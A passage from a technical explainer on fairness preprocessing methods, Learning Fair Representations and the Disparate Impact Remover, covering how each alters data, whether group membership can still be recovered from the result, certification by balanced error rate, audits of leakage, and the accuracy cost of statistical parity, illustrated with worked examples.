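| 0.9 | 612.5 | 637.5 | 12.8% | 19% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 625 | 625 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 |

The employer still fails the four-fifths rule at λ = 0.9, because the ratio doesn't reach 0.8 until λ is about 0.95. These figures depend on the cut-off, so a user can't work out the ratio from the repair level alone and has to measure it on the classifier's decisions.

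Combinatorial repair chooses each person's new value from values already in the data. It takes the value at that person's rank in each group and sorts these values into a list. It then moves the person's value part of the way towards the middle of the list, rounding to a position that exists. Geometric repair instead moves values along the number line, so it could produce a value that doesn't occur in the data, such as 2.5 children.

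Combinatorial repair may not preserve rank within a group. Suppose there are five groups, and Anna and Beth belong to the same one. Anna scored 600, and the scores at her rank across the groups are 400, 400, 410, 590 and 600. Beth ranks slightly higher with 610, and the scores at her rank are 402, 403, 412, 610 and 700. At λ = 0.5, Anna moves from fifth place in her list to fourth and gets 590. Beth moves from fourth place in hers to 3.5, which rounds down to third, and gets 412. She was 10 points ahead of Anna and is now 178 behind. Geometric repair at the same level would keep Beth ahead, with 511 to Anna's 505.

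Feldman and colleagues also have no proof that a higher λ always makes it harder to infer people's groups from data with a combinatorial repair, though they conjecture that it does. In their experiments, the two versions gave similar results, and they conclude that either is usable. Geometric repair has better guarantees, and the R package fairmodels implements it in its function *Disparate impact remover*.

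### What stays the same and what is lost

DIR leaves the labels unchanged so that a classifier can still learn to predict them. Feldman and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that changed some people's recorded outcomes. The repair also doesn't use the labels, so the same repaired dataset can be used to predict income, loan repayment or another outcome. If the labels reflect past discrimination, the classifier still learns from those biased outcomes, but with features that carry less information about which group each person belongs to.

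The protected attribute also stays in the file. AIF360's code copies the original column back in after the repair. Whoever trains the classifier must remove it, because a classifier given each person's sex can use it directly instead of relying on proxies. Feldman and colleagues removed all protected attributes from the features before training.

A full repair preserves the order of people within each group but can change the order of people from different groups. In the test score example, a woman who scored 600 is half a standard deviation above the women's mean, so her repaired score is 512.5. Before the repair, she was 100 points ahead of the man who scored 500, and afterwards she is 112.5 points behind him.

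Whether this is a correction or a mistake depends on why the groups' scores differed. If the test understates men's ability, a man and a woman at the same rank within their groups may be equally able, and the original scores ordered them wrongly. If the women were better prepared, the repair discards accurate information about who will do well. DIR cannot distinguish these cases, because both could produce the same scores.

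The Texas Top 10% Rule uses the same logic. Under it, the University of Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class in the state, so students are ranked only against others at their own school. Feldman and colleagues mention this rule to show that the groups can be defined by something other than the protected attribute, in this case high school, which correlates with race.

### Buckets and ties

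The formulas assume that every group has someone at every rank. Real groups differ in size and have gaps, so Feldman and colleagues sort people into quantile buckets. For each feature, the smallest group determines the number of buckets. They divide the larger groups into the same number of buckets and take the median value in each one. The fully repaired value for a bucket is the median of these medians across groups.

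With three women and nine men, for example, there are three buckets:

| Bucket | Women | Men | Men's median | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 500 | 350, 360, 370 | 360 | 430 |
| Middle | 560 | 390, 400, 410 | 400 | 480 |
| Highest | 650 | 430, 450, 500 | 450 | 550 |

The men who scored 430, 450 and 500 all end up with 550. The repair doesn't reverse the order of any two men, but it erases the differences within each bucket. When one group is small, the repaired data is coarser for everyone.

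The fairmodels version limits the number of buckets further, to at most 101, or fewer if any group has fewer distinct values. If one group has only three distinct values for a feature, everyone else's values collapse to three as well. This happens at every repair level, so even λ = 0, which should leave the data unchanged, usually changes it slightly. The documentation warns that the effect can be large for small groups and for features with few values.

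Ties cause a more serious problem. Suppose a column records whether applicants have a driving licence (1) or not (0), and 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men have a 0. The formula gives every woman without a licence a rank of 0.7. At that rank the women's value is 0 and the men's is 1, so her repaired value is 0.5. Every man without a licence has rank 0.4, where both groups have a 0, so his repaired value is 0. In the repaired column, only women have the value 0.5 and only men have the value 0, so the groups are easier to tell apart than in the original column.

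The fairmodels code handles this column differently but no better. It makes two buckets, divided at rank 0.5, and puts all the women in the upper one. Every woman then has a licence in the altered data, at any repair level, while the men's values do not change.

One solution is to rank tied people in random order. Four in seven of the women without a licence would get 0 and the rest 0.5, while half the men with a licence would get 0.5 and the other half 1. Both groups would then have 40 percent at 0, 30 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 1. However, two women with identical records may then receive different values. DIR works best with features such as test scores or incomes, where few people share the same number.

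### Features without an order

People can't be ranked on a feature such as occupation or country of birth, because its categories have no natural order. Feldman and colleagues removed all such features before their experiments. They converted ordered categories, such as levels of education, to whole numbers and repaired them like any other feature.

Removing a feature loses the information it carried about the label. Leaving it in unrepaired is also risky, because it can still act as a proxy for the protected attribute. Existing software makes it easy to leave a feature unrepaired by accident. The fairmodels version repairs only the numerical columns that the user names and returns the others unchanged. AIF360 uses the BlackBoxAuditing package for the repair, and users of that package can also list features to skip, according to PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*.

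A common workaround is to give each category its own column of zeros and ones, such as one for "nurse" and one for "engineer". DIR can process these columns because they are technically numerical, but they consist almost entirely of ties.

### More than one protected attribute

To protect both race and sex, DIR can treat each combination of the two as a group. For the Adult dataset, Feldman and colleagues used four groups: white women, white men, non-white women and non-white men. With four groups, the median at each rank is the midpoint of the two middle values.

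Repairing for the combinations of attributes protects against disparities that don't appear when each attribute is considered separately. Suppose the four groups are equally large, and an employer hires white women and non-white men at the same rate but rejects all non-white women and white men. Women and men then have the same selection rate, and so do white and non-white applicants.

However, the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands make 30 groups. The 1,000 customers in German Credit would then average about 33 per group. If the smallest group had three members, everyone's data would be sorted into three buckets. Feldman and colleagues found that repairing Adult for both race and sex made predictions only slightly worse than repairing it for one of them, but they attribute this partly to the size of the dataset,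 which left enough people in each group.

Software differs in how it handles combinations of protected attributes. AIF360's version accepts only one attribute, so a user would first have to combine several into a single column. Lale, a library with its own interface to AIF360's version, defines the reference group as people who are in the reference group for every attribute, such as white men. If everyone else forms a single second group, differences between, say, white women and non-white women remain in the data.

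### Repairing a new applicant's data

A classifier trained on repaired data also needs repaired data when it makes decisions. In *Bias Mitigation in Credit Scoring by Disparate Impact Removal*, MathWorks tells users to transform their test data before making predictions. Repairing a new applicant's data requires the quantiles from the training data and the applicant's group, because the formula uses a different distribution function for each group. In the test score example, a score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 437.5 for a woman.

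The classifier doesn't need to use each applicant's group as an input if an impartial party carries out the repair. But someone still has to collect every applicant's group, and the decision depends on it. Unlike DIR, LFR can avoid this if it uses the same feature weights for everyone.

AIF360's code calculates new quantiles from each dataset it receives instead of storing those from the training data. According to the AIF360 documentation, test data will undergo the same transformation as the training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both. Otherwise, an applicant's repaired score depends on who else is in the batch. A man who scored 500 would get a lower repaired score if he applied alongside unusually strong men, because he would rank lower among them. A single applicant has no meaningful rank, so an organization that decides on applications one by one would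 need software that keeps the training quantiles.

### The two procedures side by side

DIR is much simpler to run than LFR. It has one setting with a fixed range, and its formulas always give the same result on the same data. An LFR user has to choose the number of prototypes and three weights. An older AIF360 interface defaults to 5 prototypes and weights of 0.01, 1 and 50.

DIR's output also looks more familiar, because a test score is still a number in the test score column, but the number's meaning has changed. A repaired score of 625 indicates a person's standing within their group and gives little information about how many questions they answered correctly. The Alan Turing Institute's *Disparate Impact Remover*, a summary of the method, warns that the repair may create artificial distributions that don't match real-world data.

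| | LFR | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | The whole record at once; some versions also replace the labels | Each ordered feature separately; the labels stay the same |
| What it learns | Prototypes, their scores and sometimes feature weights, using the labels | Only the quantiles of each group, without using the labels |
| How the user tunes it | The number of prototypes and three weights | The repair level, from 0 to 1 |
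| Whether the result is readable | Hardly, as probabilities; partly, as reconstructed records | Yes, but values now express rank within a group |

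## Can group membership still be recovered from the altered data?

Both methods rely on the idea that a classifier cannot select groups at different rates if the only data it uses contain no information about group membership. The idea is correct, and Feldman and colleagues used it to build a test that an outsider can run. But each method enforces a weaker condition than this, so the altered data can still reveal a person's group.

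### From unequal decisions to a guess about the group

Suppose an employer selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and a larger share b of the advantaged group. Guessing "advantaged" for everyone selected and "disadvantaged" for everyone rejected is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − b of the advantaged group, so the balanced error rate of this guess is

BER = (β + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 − (b − β) / 2

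The wider the gap in selection rates, the better the guess. If the disparate impact ratio β / b is 0.8 or less, then b is at least 1.25β and the gap is at least 0.25β. Therefore

BER ≤ 1/2 − β/8

With β = 0.4, the threshold is 0.45. An employer who selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men has a ratio of exactly 0.8. Guessing that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman is wrong for 40 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men. The BER is the average of these two error rates, 0.45.

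The converse also holds. If a rule mislabels a share β of the disadvantaged group as advantaged and predicts people's groups with a BER of 1/2 − β/8 or less, an employer could select everyone the rule labels advantaged, and the ratio would be 0.8 or less. A rule that predicts the group this well can therefore be used to produce a disparity, and vice versa. Del Barrio and colleagues prove this for any ratio τ in place of 0.8, with a threshold of 1/2 − (β/2)(1/τ − 1). For a stricter ratio of 0.9, the threshold at β = 0.4 rises to about 0.48.

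They also give a formula for the lowest BER that any predictor can reach:

lowest BER = (1 − d) / 2

Here d is the total variation distance between the groups. Any set of records contains some share of each group, and d is the largest possible difference between those two shares. If the set with the largest difference contains 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, d is 0.2 and the lowest BER is 0.4. No classifier can have a gap in selection rates larger than d.

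### The certification test

With this theorem, the inspector Bob can check the employer Alice's data without seeing her algorithm. He trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features, trying to minimize BER. He then estimates β and certifies the data as free from disparate impact if his BER is above the threshold 1/2 − β/8. If he knows β only roughly, he can use the lowest plausible value, which gives the strictest threshold.

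Feldman and colleagues predict group membership with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. They adapt it by weighting the errors so that both groups count equally, whatever their size.

At low selection rates, data pass the test only if group membership can barely be predicted from them. About 11 percent of the women in Adult earn more than $50,000. For a classifier that selects women at that rate, the balanced error rate (BER) must exceed 0.486. A BER measured on 100 women and 100 men has a standard error of about 0.035, so a test of that size cannot distinguish 0.486 from 0.5, the rate expected from chance. Feldman and colleagues suggest converting the uncertainty in the BER into a range of possible disparate impact ratios.

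"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" tried the test on Adult, German Credit and the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotions. For the original and 20 repaired versions of each dataset, it measured how well the protected attribute could be predicted and compared this to the ratio that resulted when a classifier predicted the actual label. No version that passed had a ratio far below 0.8. A few versions close to the threshold passed with ratios slightly below 0.8, probably because of errors in the estimate of β.

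However, the experiment used only three simple types of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine add up weighted features, and Gaussian naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class. None of them models interactions between features, so the experiment doesn't show that a more flexible classifier would fail to recover group membership from the certified data.

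### The test is only as good as the predictor

The certificate is valid if Bob has found the lowest BER that any predictor could reach. In practice, he knows only the BER of the predictor he trained. If that BER is 0.49 but a better predictor could reach 0.30, he certifies data that allow a large disparity.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. They see this as an advantage, because the advances that let algorithms use subtle patterns also help inspectors find them. But Bob may run his test years before a vendor trains a classifier on the data, and the vendor's newer software could find a pattern that he missed.

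In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a model for tabular data together with an adversary, a part of the network that tries to predict the protected attribute while the rest learns to make this harder. They then tested how well linear predictors could recover the attribute from the model's internal representation. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUC was 0.746 for an ordinary model and 0.542 for theirs, where 0.5 is chance level. They used only linear predictors, so a nonlinear one might still recover the group. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes how a separate classifier, trained after adversarial training, could still recover attributes that the training was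 supposed to hide.

### Low selection rates escape the certificate

Even with a perfect predictor, the certificate covers only classifiers that select at least a share β of the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lowest possible BER is 0.46. The total variation distance is then 0.08, so an employer who selects a share β of one group can select at most β + 0.08 of the other:

| Selected from the disadvantaged group | Most that the employer could select from the other group | Lowest possible ratio | BER needed to pass |
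|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 0.83 | above 0.45 |
| 32% | 40% | 0.80 | above 0.46 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.71 | above 0.475 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.56 | above 0.4875 |

Suppose that 10 percent of women and 18 percent of men hold a certain professional licence, and the data contain no other difference between the two groups. The lowest BER is 0.46, as in the table, so the data pass at β = 0.4, where the threshold is 0.45. But an employer who hires only licence holders selects women at 0.56 times the rate of men.

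Feldman and colleagues note that the guarantee becomes meaningless as β approaches zero, and that a company could exploit this. It could interview many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which would lower the group's selection rate and make discrimination harder to detect. An impartial party that prepares data for unknown vendors has a similar problem, because it doesn't know how selective they will be. It would be safer to state the range of selection rates that a certificate covers, which in this example is anything above 32 percent.

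Average measures are particularly bad at detecting rare but revealing values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a dataset in which a fifth of people belonged to a group and 1 percent had a rare value of some feature. In the strongest version, 92 percent of those with that value were group members. Yet the AUC for predicting the group from the feature was only 0.51, because the feature barely helped predict membership for the other 99 percent.

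These figures imply that about 4.6 percent of the group had the rare value, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else. A lender that made its best offer only to people with this value would create a very large disparity. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value or range of values instead of an average.

### DIR misses combinations of features

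DIR gives each feature the same distribution in every group, but it doesn't do this for combinations of features. Suppose the data record whether applicants have a degree and whether they have a licence, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| | Neither (0,0) | Degree only (1,0) | Licence only (0,1) | Both (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Group B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Half of each group has a degree, and half has a licence. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so DIR changes nothing at any repair level. But people in group A have both qualifications or neither, while people in group B have exactly one, so the two columns together reveal everyone's group and the lowest possible BER is zero. An employer who requires both qualifications selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

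The certification test can fail on these data too. If the groups are the same size, a linear support vector machine trained to predict the group gives both features a weight of zero, because any weight that improves predictions for one kind of applicant worsens them equally for another. Bob would then measure a BER of 0.5 and certify the data.

Repairing features in pairs would not fully solve the problem, because three features together can reveal the group even when every pair is balanced.

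Sharma uses the term "complex proxy" for a set of features that together are linked to the protected attribute. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) uses a simulated example to show that treating a complex proxy one feature at a time can be misleading. Two features together carried information about the group, and deleting one of them raised the measured discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 percent.

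Real data are rarely as extreme as the degree and licence example, but milder versions are plausible. For example, two test scores might each follow the same bell curve in both groups after repair. In group A, people who do well on one test usually do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.8, while in group B the scores are unrelated. DIR leaves this difference in place because it keeps everyone's rank within their group on each test. If an employer simply averages the two scores and selects people whose average is above the mean by more than one standard deviation of a single test, about 14.6 percent of group A and 7.9 percent of group B qualify, a ratio of 0.54.

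The effect was much smaller in the one direct comparison on Adult. Del Barrio and colleagues predicted income from five numerical features, and compared repairing each feature separately with repairing all five together. Without repair, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was about 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.48 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Separate repair brought the ratios to 0.94 and 1.09, and joint repair brought both to 1. The disparities left by separate repair were small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring for income prediction with these features, but the classifiers were trained to predict income, not sex, and the experiment did not measure how well someone could recover sex from the repaired data.

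Partial repair can also leave group membership fully recoverable, even from a single feature. In an example based on one by del Barrio and colleagues, men's scores are spread evenly between 400 and 410 and women's between 500 and 510. Geometric repair at λ = 0.9 moves the men to 445–455 and the women to 455–465. This shrinks the earth mover's distance between the groups by 90 percent, but the groups still don't overlap, so a cut-off of 455 selects every woman and no men. The total variation distance, which determines how well one can predict the group, is still at its maximum of 1.

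### LFR matches averages, not whole distributions

LFR uses all features together to assign people to prototypes, so it avoids DIR's problem with combinations of features. But LFR's parity term compares only the groups' average assignment probabilities, and two groups can have the same average even if no member of one has the same probabilities as any member of the other.

Suppose there is one feature, with prototypes at 0 and 2. Everyone in group A has the value 1, halfway between them. Half of group B has the value 0 and the other half has the value 2. With the squared distance and a feature weight of 1, the probabilities are:

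| | First prototype | Second prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of group B | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The other half of group B | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average of each group | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The parity term L_z is zero, but if the prototypes have scores of 0 and 1, an employer with a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from group A and half of group B. The probabilities also reveal everyone's group, since a person is in group B if either probability is above 0.6 and in group A otherwise. Zemel and colleagues tested for leakage with a linear predictor of the group, which here would give both groups the same average score and appear to show no leakage.

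The vendor can't infer group membership this way if it receives only one prototype per person, drawn at random according to that person's probabilities. Each person in group A has an even chance of drawing either prototype. Each person in group B is almost certain to draw a particular one, but half the group draws each. The vendor therefore sees the same even split in both groups and can't tell whether a person's probabilities were 0.50 or 0.98. An employer who selects everyone with the second prototype selects half of each group.

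When L_z is not exactly zero, it still determines how much the sampled prototype reveals. The total variation distance between the groups' draws is half of L_z, so

lowest BER = 1/2 − L_z / 4

If L_z is 0.02 on fresh data, the lowest possible BER is 0.495. A vendor who selects 10 percent of the disadvantaged group can then select at most 11 percent of the other group, a ratio of at least 0.91. One can establish this without training a predictor, because there are only a few prototypes and one can directly compare the share of each group assigned to each prototype. The guarantee weakens at very low selection rates. If the vendor selects 1 percent of the disadvantaged group, the ratio could be as low as 0.5.

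The random draw is essential because giving each person their most likely prototype, though it avoids leaving decisions to chance, can reveal group membership even when L_z is small. For example, if everyone in group A had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they would all get the first prototype, compared with only half of group B, while L_z would be just 0.02.

### Why deterministic networks tend to keep the information

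Most later methods in this family use neural networks instead of prototypes. A network passes each record through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function, such as an S-shaped curve. The output of one of these layers is the new representation, Z.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, prove that such a network cannot remove information about the group if it is deterministic and one-to-one. Deterministic means that the same record always gives the same output, and one-to-one means that different records never share an output. The proof uses mutual information, I(X; S), which measures how much knowing the record X reduces uncertainty about the group S. It can be written as

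I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For data with a finite number of possible records, a one-to-one network only relabels them. Relabelling changes neither H(X) nor H(X, S), and H(S) doesn't involve the records at all. Therefore I(Z; S) = I(X; S). In principle, one could look up which record produced each output and predict the group exactly as well as before.

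Reducing the number of columns doesn't necessarily hide group membership. In the degree and licence example, a layer could combine the two columns into one number, 0.6 × degree + 0.4 × licence. People in group A would then have a value of 0 or 1 and people in group B a value of 0.4 or 0.6, so the group could still be fully recovered.

Cerrato and colleagues state the theorem's one-to-one condition for the activation function, but their proof needs it to hold for the whole layer. A layer that gives the licence a weight of zero maps people with and without a licence to the same output. In this example, that removes all information about the group, because group membership cannot be recovered from the degree alone. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about typical networks, whose trained weights rarely merge the right records, than as proof that a deterministic network can never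 remove information.

Cerrato and colleagues list several exceptions themselves:

- Some activation functions are not one-to-one. The common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so different records can end up with the same output.
- Representations with few possible values, such as low-precision numbers or hard clusters, also force different people to share an output.
- Networks that add randomness are not deterministic, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

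They also point out that information can remain in a representation but become harder to use. If the network places members of different groups very close together, a real classifier may fail to separate them, and a computer may round their values to the same number.

The same reasoning applies to LFR's vector of probabilities, although LFR is not a neural network, because the vector is deterministic and usually differs from person to person. It does not apply to the sampled prototype, which is random and has few possible values. It also does not apply to DIR, which uses each person's group when it repairs their data. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 can both receive 625, whereas a one-to-one function would keep their records distinct.

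### What the audits found

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, including LFR, on six datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset, and census datasets from Alaska and Hawaii. They split each dataset into training and test data in 15 ways, tuned each method, and then refitted it with 11 strengths of the fairness term, from zero to the maximum. This took about 225,000 model fits.

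They then tried to predict the protected attribute from each representation using automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tests many types of classifier and settings and keeps the best. This took another 110,000 fits. It is a much harder test than using a few hand-picked classifiers, as was common in earlier work.

Four of the eight methods used randomness or only a few possible values, and with a strong fairness term AutoML could do little better than guess the group from their representations. One of these four was a deterministic version of a random method, with low-precision values, so low precision can be enough to hide the group without randomness. The other four methods, including LFR, were deterministic and used continuous values. AutoML predicted the group from their representations well above chance at many or all strengths of the fairness term.

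Cerrato and colleagues tested the AIF360 version of LFR, which returned the same continuous values every time they ran it on the same data. They note that the original paper seems to describe random assignment to discrete prototypes. Their audit therefore shows that group membership can be recovered from the output of the common software, but they did not test randomly assigned prototypes.

The tuning may also have made the methods look worse. Cerrato and colleagues chose the settings that best predicted the label with the fairness term switched off, and kept them when they switched it on. Settings chosen to hide group membership might have made it harder to recover.

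LFR and the other methods that leaked group membership often led to decisions about as fair as the methods that hid it. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the final classifier is weak. If the label and the group are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also separates the groups poorly. A vendor who trains a stronger classifier on the same representation could bring the disparity back. Fair decisions by one classifier are therefore not evidence that the data are safe to pass on.

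A newer audit supports the finding that most well-known methods fail to remove information about group membership. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 experiments on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. They tried to recover the group with logistic regression, boosted trees and three small neural networks. For the tabular data, they used fair normalizing flows, the method they had found to work best. On Adult, it reduced the score for recovering sex from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. On a Dutch census dataset, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.52.

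Group membership was harder to hide in X-rays. None of the 18 representations meant to hide the patient's group among people with the same diagnosis passed a test of whether predictions of the group were close to chance. Parikh and colleagues also found that using one type of predictor was not enough to judge a representation. Bob's certification test has the same weakness.

Neither audit included DIR, and Parikh and colleagues did not test LFR. There is therefore less published evidence on how well someone could recover the group from DIR's output, and the predictors that Feldman and colleagues used would miss the kind of feature combination that DIR leaves in place.

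A representation that hides group membership can also stop hiding it when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group, perhaps because new diagnostic criteria fit that group better. More of its members then have records typical of sick people, so the groups' distributions differ more even though the representation hasn't changed. A certificate for last year's applicants may therefore not hold for this year's.

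Parikh and colleagues argue that not every trace of the group is a fault. A model that uses only symptoms may reveal a patient's sex because the disease is more common in one sex. If the group can be recovered, some classifier could produce a disparity, though a particular vendor's classifier may not. That possibility prevents an impartial party from guaranteeing parity for every classifier the vendor might use. Someone who controls the final classifier can check its decisions for disparity directly.

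## How much accuracy must be given up for parity?

When two groups have different base rates, parity requires giving up some accuracy, whatever method produces it. LFR and DIR can add to this loss by discarding information that a classifier could have used without violating parity.

### The minimum cost of parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under statistical parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified. If the employer selects 45 from each group, at least 5 decisions about women and 5 about men must be wrong, even if the employer knows exactly who is qualified.

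The proof generalizes this. Each wrong decision changes the number of people selected by one, so a group's error rate e is at least the difference between its base rate p and its selection rate r. Under parity, r is the same for women and men, so

e_w + e_m ≥ |p_w − r| + |r − p_m| ≥ |p_w − p_m|

The last step holds because the distance from p_w to r plus the distance from r to p_m is at least the distance from p_w to p_m. In the example, the sum must be at least 0.10, and selecting 45 from each group gives the minimum, 0.05 + 0.05.

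The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the bound applies to every method. The bound also implies that one or both groups have an error rate of at least half the gap. Allowing the selection rates to differ by some amount lowers the bound by the same amount.

When decisions are based only on the altered data, the two groups' selection rates can differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the groups' altered data. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the gap in base rates minus d. This minimum rises as group membership becomes harder to infer from the altered data, because d shrinks.

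### The minimum on Adult

In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earn more than $50,000, a gap of 19.7 points. Men make up 67.3 percent of the dataset. Suppose a predictor knows everyone's income but has to label the same share of each group as high earners:

| Share labelled as high earners | Women mislabelled | Men mislabelled | Everyone mislabelled |
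|---|---|---|---|
| 31.0% (the men's base rate) | 19.7% | 0% | 6.4% |
| 24.6% (the overall base rate) | 13.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| 11.3% (the women's base rate) | 0% | 19.7% | 13.3% |

The two groups' error rates add up to 19.7 percent in every row, but the overall error depends on which group has more of the mistakes. Labelling women as high earners at the men's rate gives the lowest overall error, because there are fewer women than men. It mislabels 0.197 × 0.327 = 6.4 percent of everyone. All the mistakes are about women, and only 36 percent of the women labelled as high earners really are.

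Meeting the four-fifths rule requires giving up less accuracy than full parity. If 31.0 percent of men get the positive label, only 24.8 percent of women need to get it. Reaching that rate mislabels 13.5 percent of women, or 4.4 percent of everyone.

### Why real classifiers may lose less

These figures are for a perfect predictor, which has the most accuracy to lose. A real classifier already makes mistakes, and it can often reach parity by changing uncertain decisions. Changing a "no" to a "yes" raises the chance of a mistake from 40 to 60 percent for someone with a 40 percent chance of a positive label, but from 5 to 95 percent for someone with a 5 percent chance.

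Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with an adversary that tried to infer sex. Without the adversary, the network had an error rate of 15.7 percent and a gap in selection rates of 18.9 points. With the adversary at a moderate setting, the gap fell to 3.2 points and the error rose only to 16.6 percent. A setting ten times as strong raised the error to 20.1 percent but reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points. Greater parity can hardly explain that last increase in error, since the gap barely changed.

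The best possible classifier under parity uses a different cut-off for each group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this fact to estimate the lowest achievable error at each level of disparity. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive label. With Adult's group sizes, the cut-offs are

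men: 1/2 + c / (2 × 0.673)  and  women: 1/2 − c / (2 × 0.327)

where c is a number that the user raises from zero until the disparity is small enough. At c = 0.1, the classifier selects men with a probability above 0.57 and women with a probability above 0.35. The women's cut-off moves further because changing the selection rate of a smaller group by one point requires fewer changed decisions.

On Adult, this estimate was below the error of every competing algorithm except one, which computes a different kind of lower bound. Several algorithms also had more error than the estimated minimum when they were not required to reduce the disparity, so part of their lost accuracy was unrelated to fairness. Sharma and colleagues did not test LFR or DIR, and they took the probabilities for Adult from a logistic regression. If those probabilities are inaccurate, the estimated minimum is too.

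### What LFR loses beyond the minimum

LFR compresses each record into a few prototypes, which can merge people whom an accurate classifier would treat differently. Suppose half of those assigned to a prototype have a 90 percent chance of a positive label and the other half have a 30 percent chance. A vendor who sees only the prototype knows just the average, 60 percent, so they select everyone and are wrong about 40 percent of them. With the original records, the vendor would select only the first half and be wrong about 20 percent of the whole group. If both kinds of people are equally common among women and men, distinguishing them would not have affected parity, so the whole loss comes from the compression.

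Even the full vector of probabilities describes each person by their distances from the same few points. Zemel and colleagues wanted to develop representations with many dimensions instead, which they thought might allow better classification.

LFR also imposes a stricter condition than equal selection rates. If a vendor selects only the people assigned to one of ten prototypes, parity requires only that the same share of each group be assigned to that prototype. LFR's parity term penalizes differences at all ten. This protects against vendors who might select from the other prototypes, but it can reduce accuracy unnecessarily for a vendor with a single known task.

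A third source of loss is that LFR minimizes a weighted sum of its aims. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that such a sum can miss some of the best compromises, whatever weights the user chooses. Suppose three models are available:

| Model | Error (%) | Gap in selection rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 |
| B | 19 | 9 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

Someone who can accept a gap of up to 10 points would choose B. But if the objective is the error plus a weight times the gap, B beats A only when the weight is above 0.36, and beats C only when it is below 0.11. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the search never returns B. The recommended alternative, minimizing the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum, can reach compromises like B.

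### What DIR loses beyond the minimum

A full DIR repair removes the original ranking between people in different groups. With a single feature, this need not reduce accuracy more than parity itself does. If a test score determines who is qualified, the repaired scores still rank women correctly among women and men among men. An employer can select the top 45 percent of each group and make no more mistakes than the bound requires.

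With several features, the loss of order can cause mistakes even when parity would have required no loss of accuracy. Suppose candidates take two tests and succeed in the job if their total score is above 1,000. Within each group, scores on the two tests are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 500. The standard deviation on the first test is 100 for women and 50 for men, and on the second it is 100 for everyone. Half of each group succeeds, so an employer who hires the candidates whose original scores total more than 1,000 achieves both parity and perfect accuracy.

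DIR gives the first test a standard deviation of 75 in both groups and leaves the second unchanged. The repair makes these two candidates identical:

| | Original scores | Original total | Succeeds | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 600 and 410 | 1,010 | Yes | 575 and 410 |
| Man | 550 and 410 | 960 | No | 575 and 410 |

A classifier that sees only the repaired scores must be wrong about one of them. If the groups are equally large, every such classifier misclassifies at least 5 percent of candidates. Removing unordered features, which the Disparate Impact Remover cannot repair, lowers accuracy further.

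Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a way to separate the two kinds of loss. They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy alone. Any accuracy this restores had been lost to the fairness constraint. If the model is still less accurate than an ordinary one, its scores are worse, and changing the cut-offs cannot bring back the missing information. They developed this method for equalized odds, but the same comparison works for parity.

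### When the recorded labels are biased

So far, a decision has counted as wrong if it disagrees with the recorded label. If the labels are biased, as at the employment bureau, lower measured accuracy can mean better decisions. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified, but past employers rejected 20 of the qualified women out of prejudice, so the records show only 30 as qualified:

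| Classifier | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% |
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 90% | 100% |

Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the earlier accuracy came from discriminatory decisions. They also point out that the exam in the firefighters' case may not perfectly measure who is good at the job.

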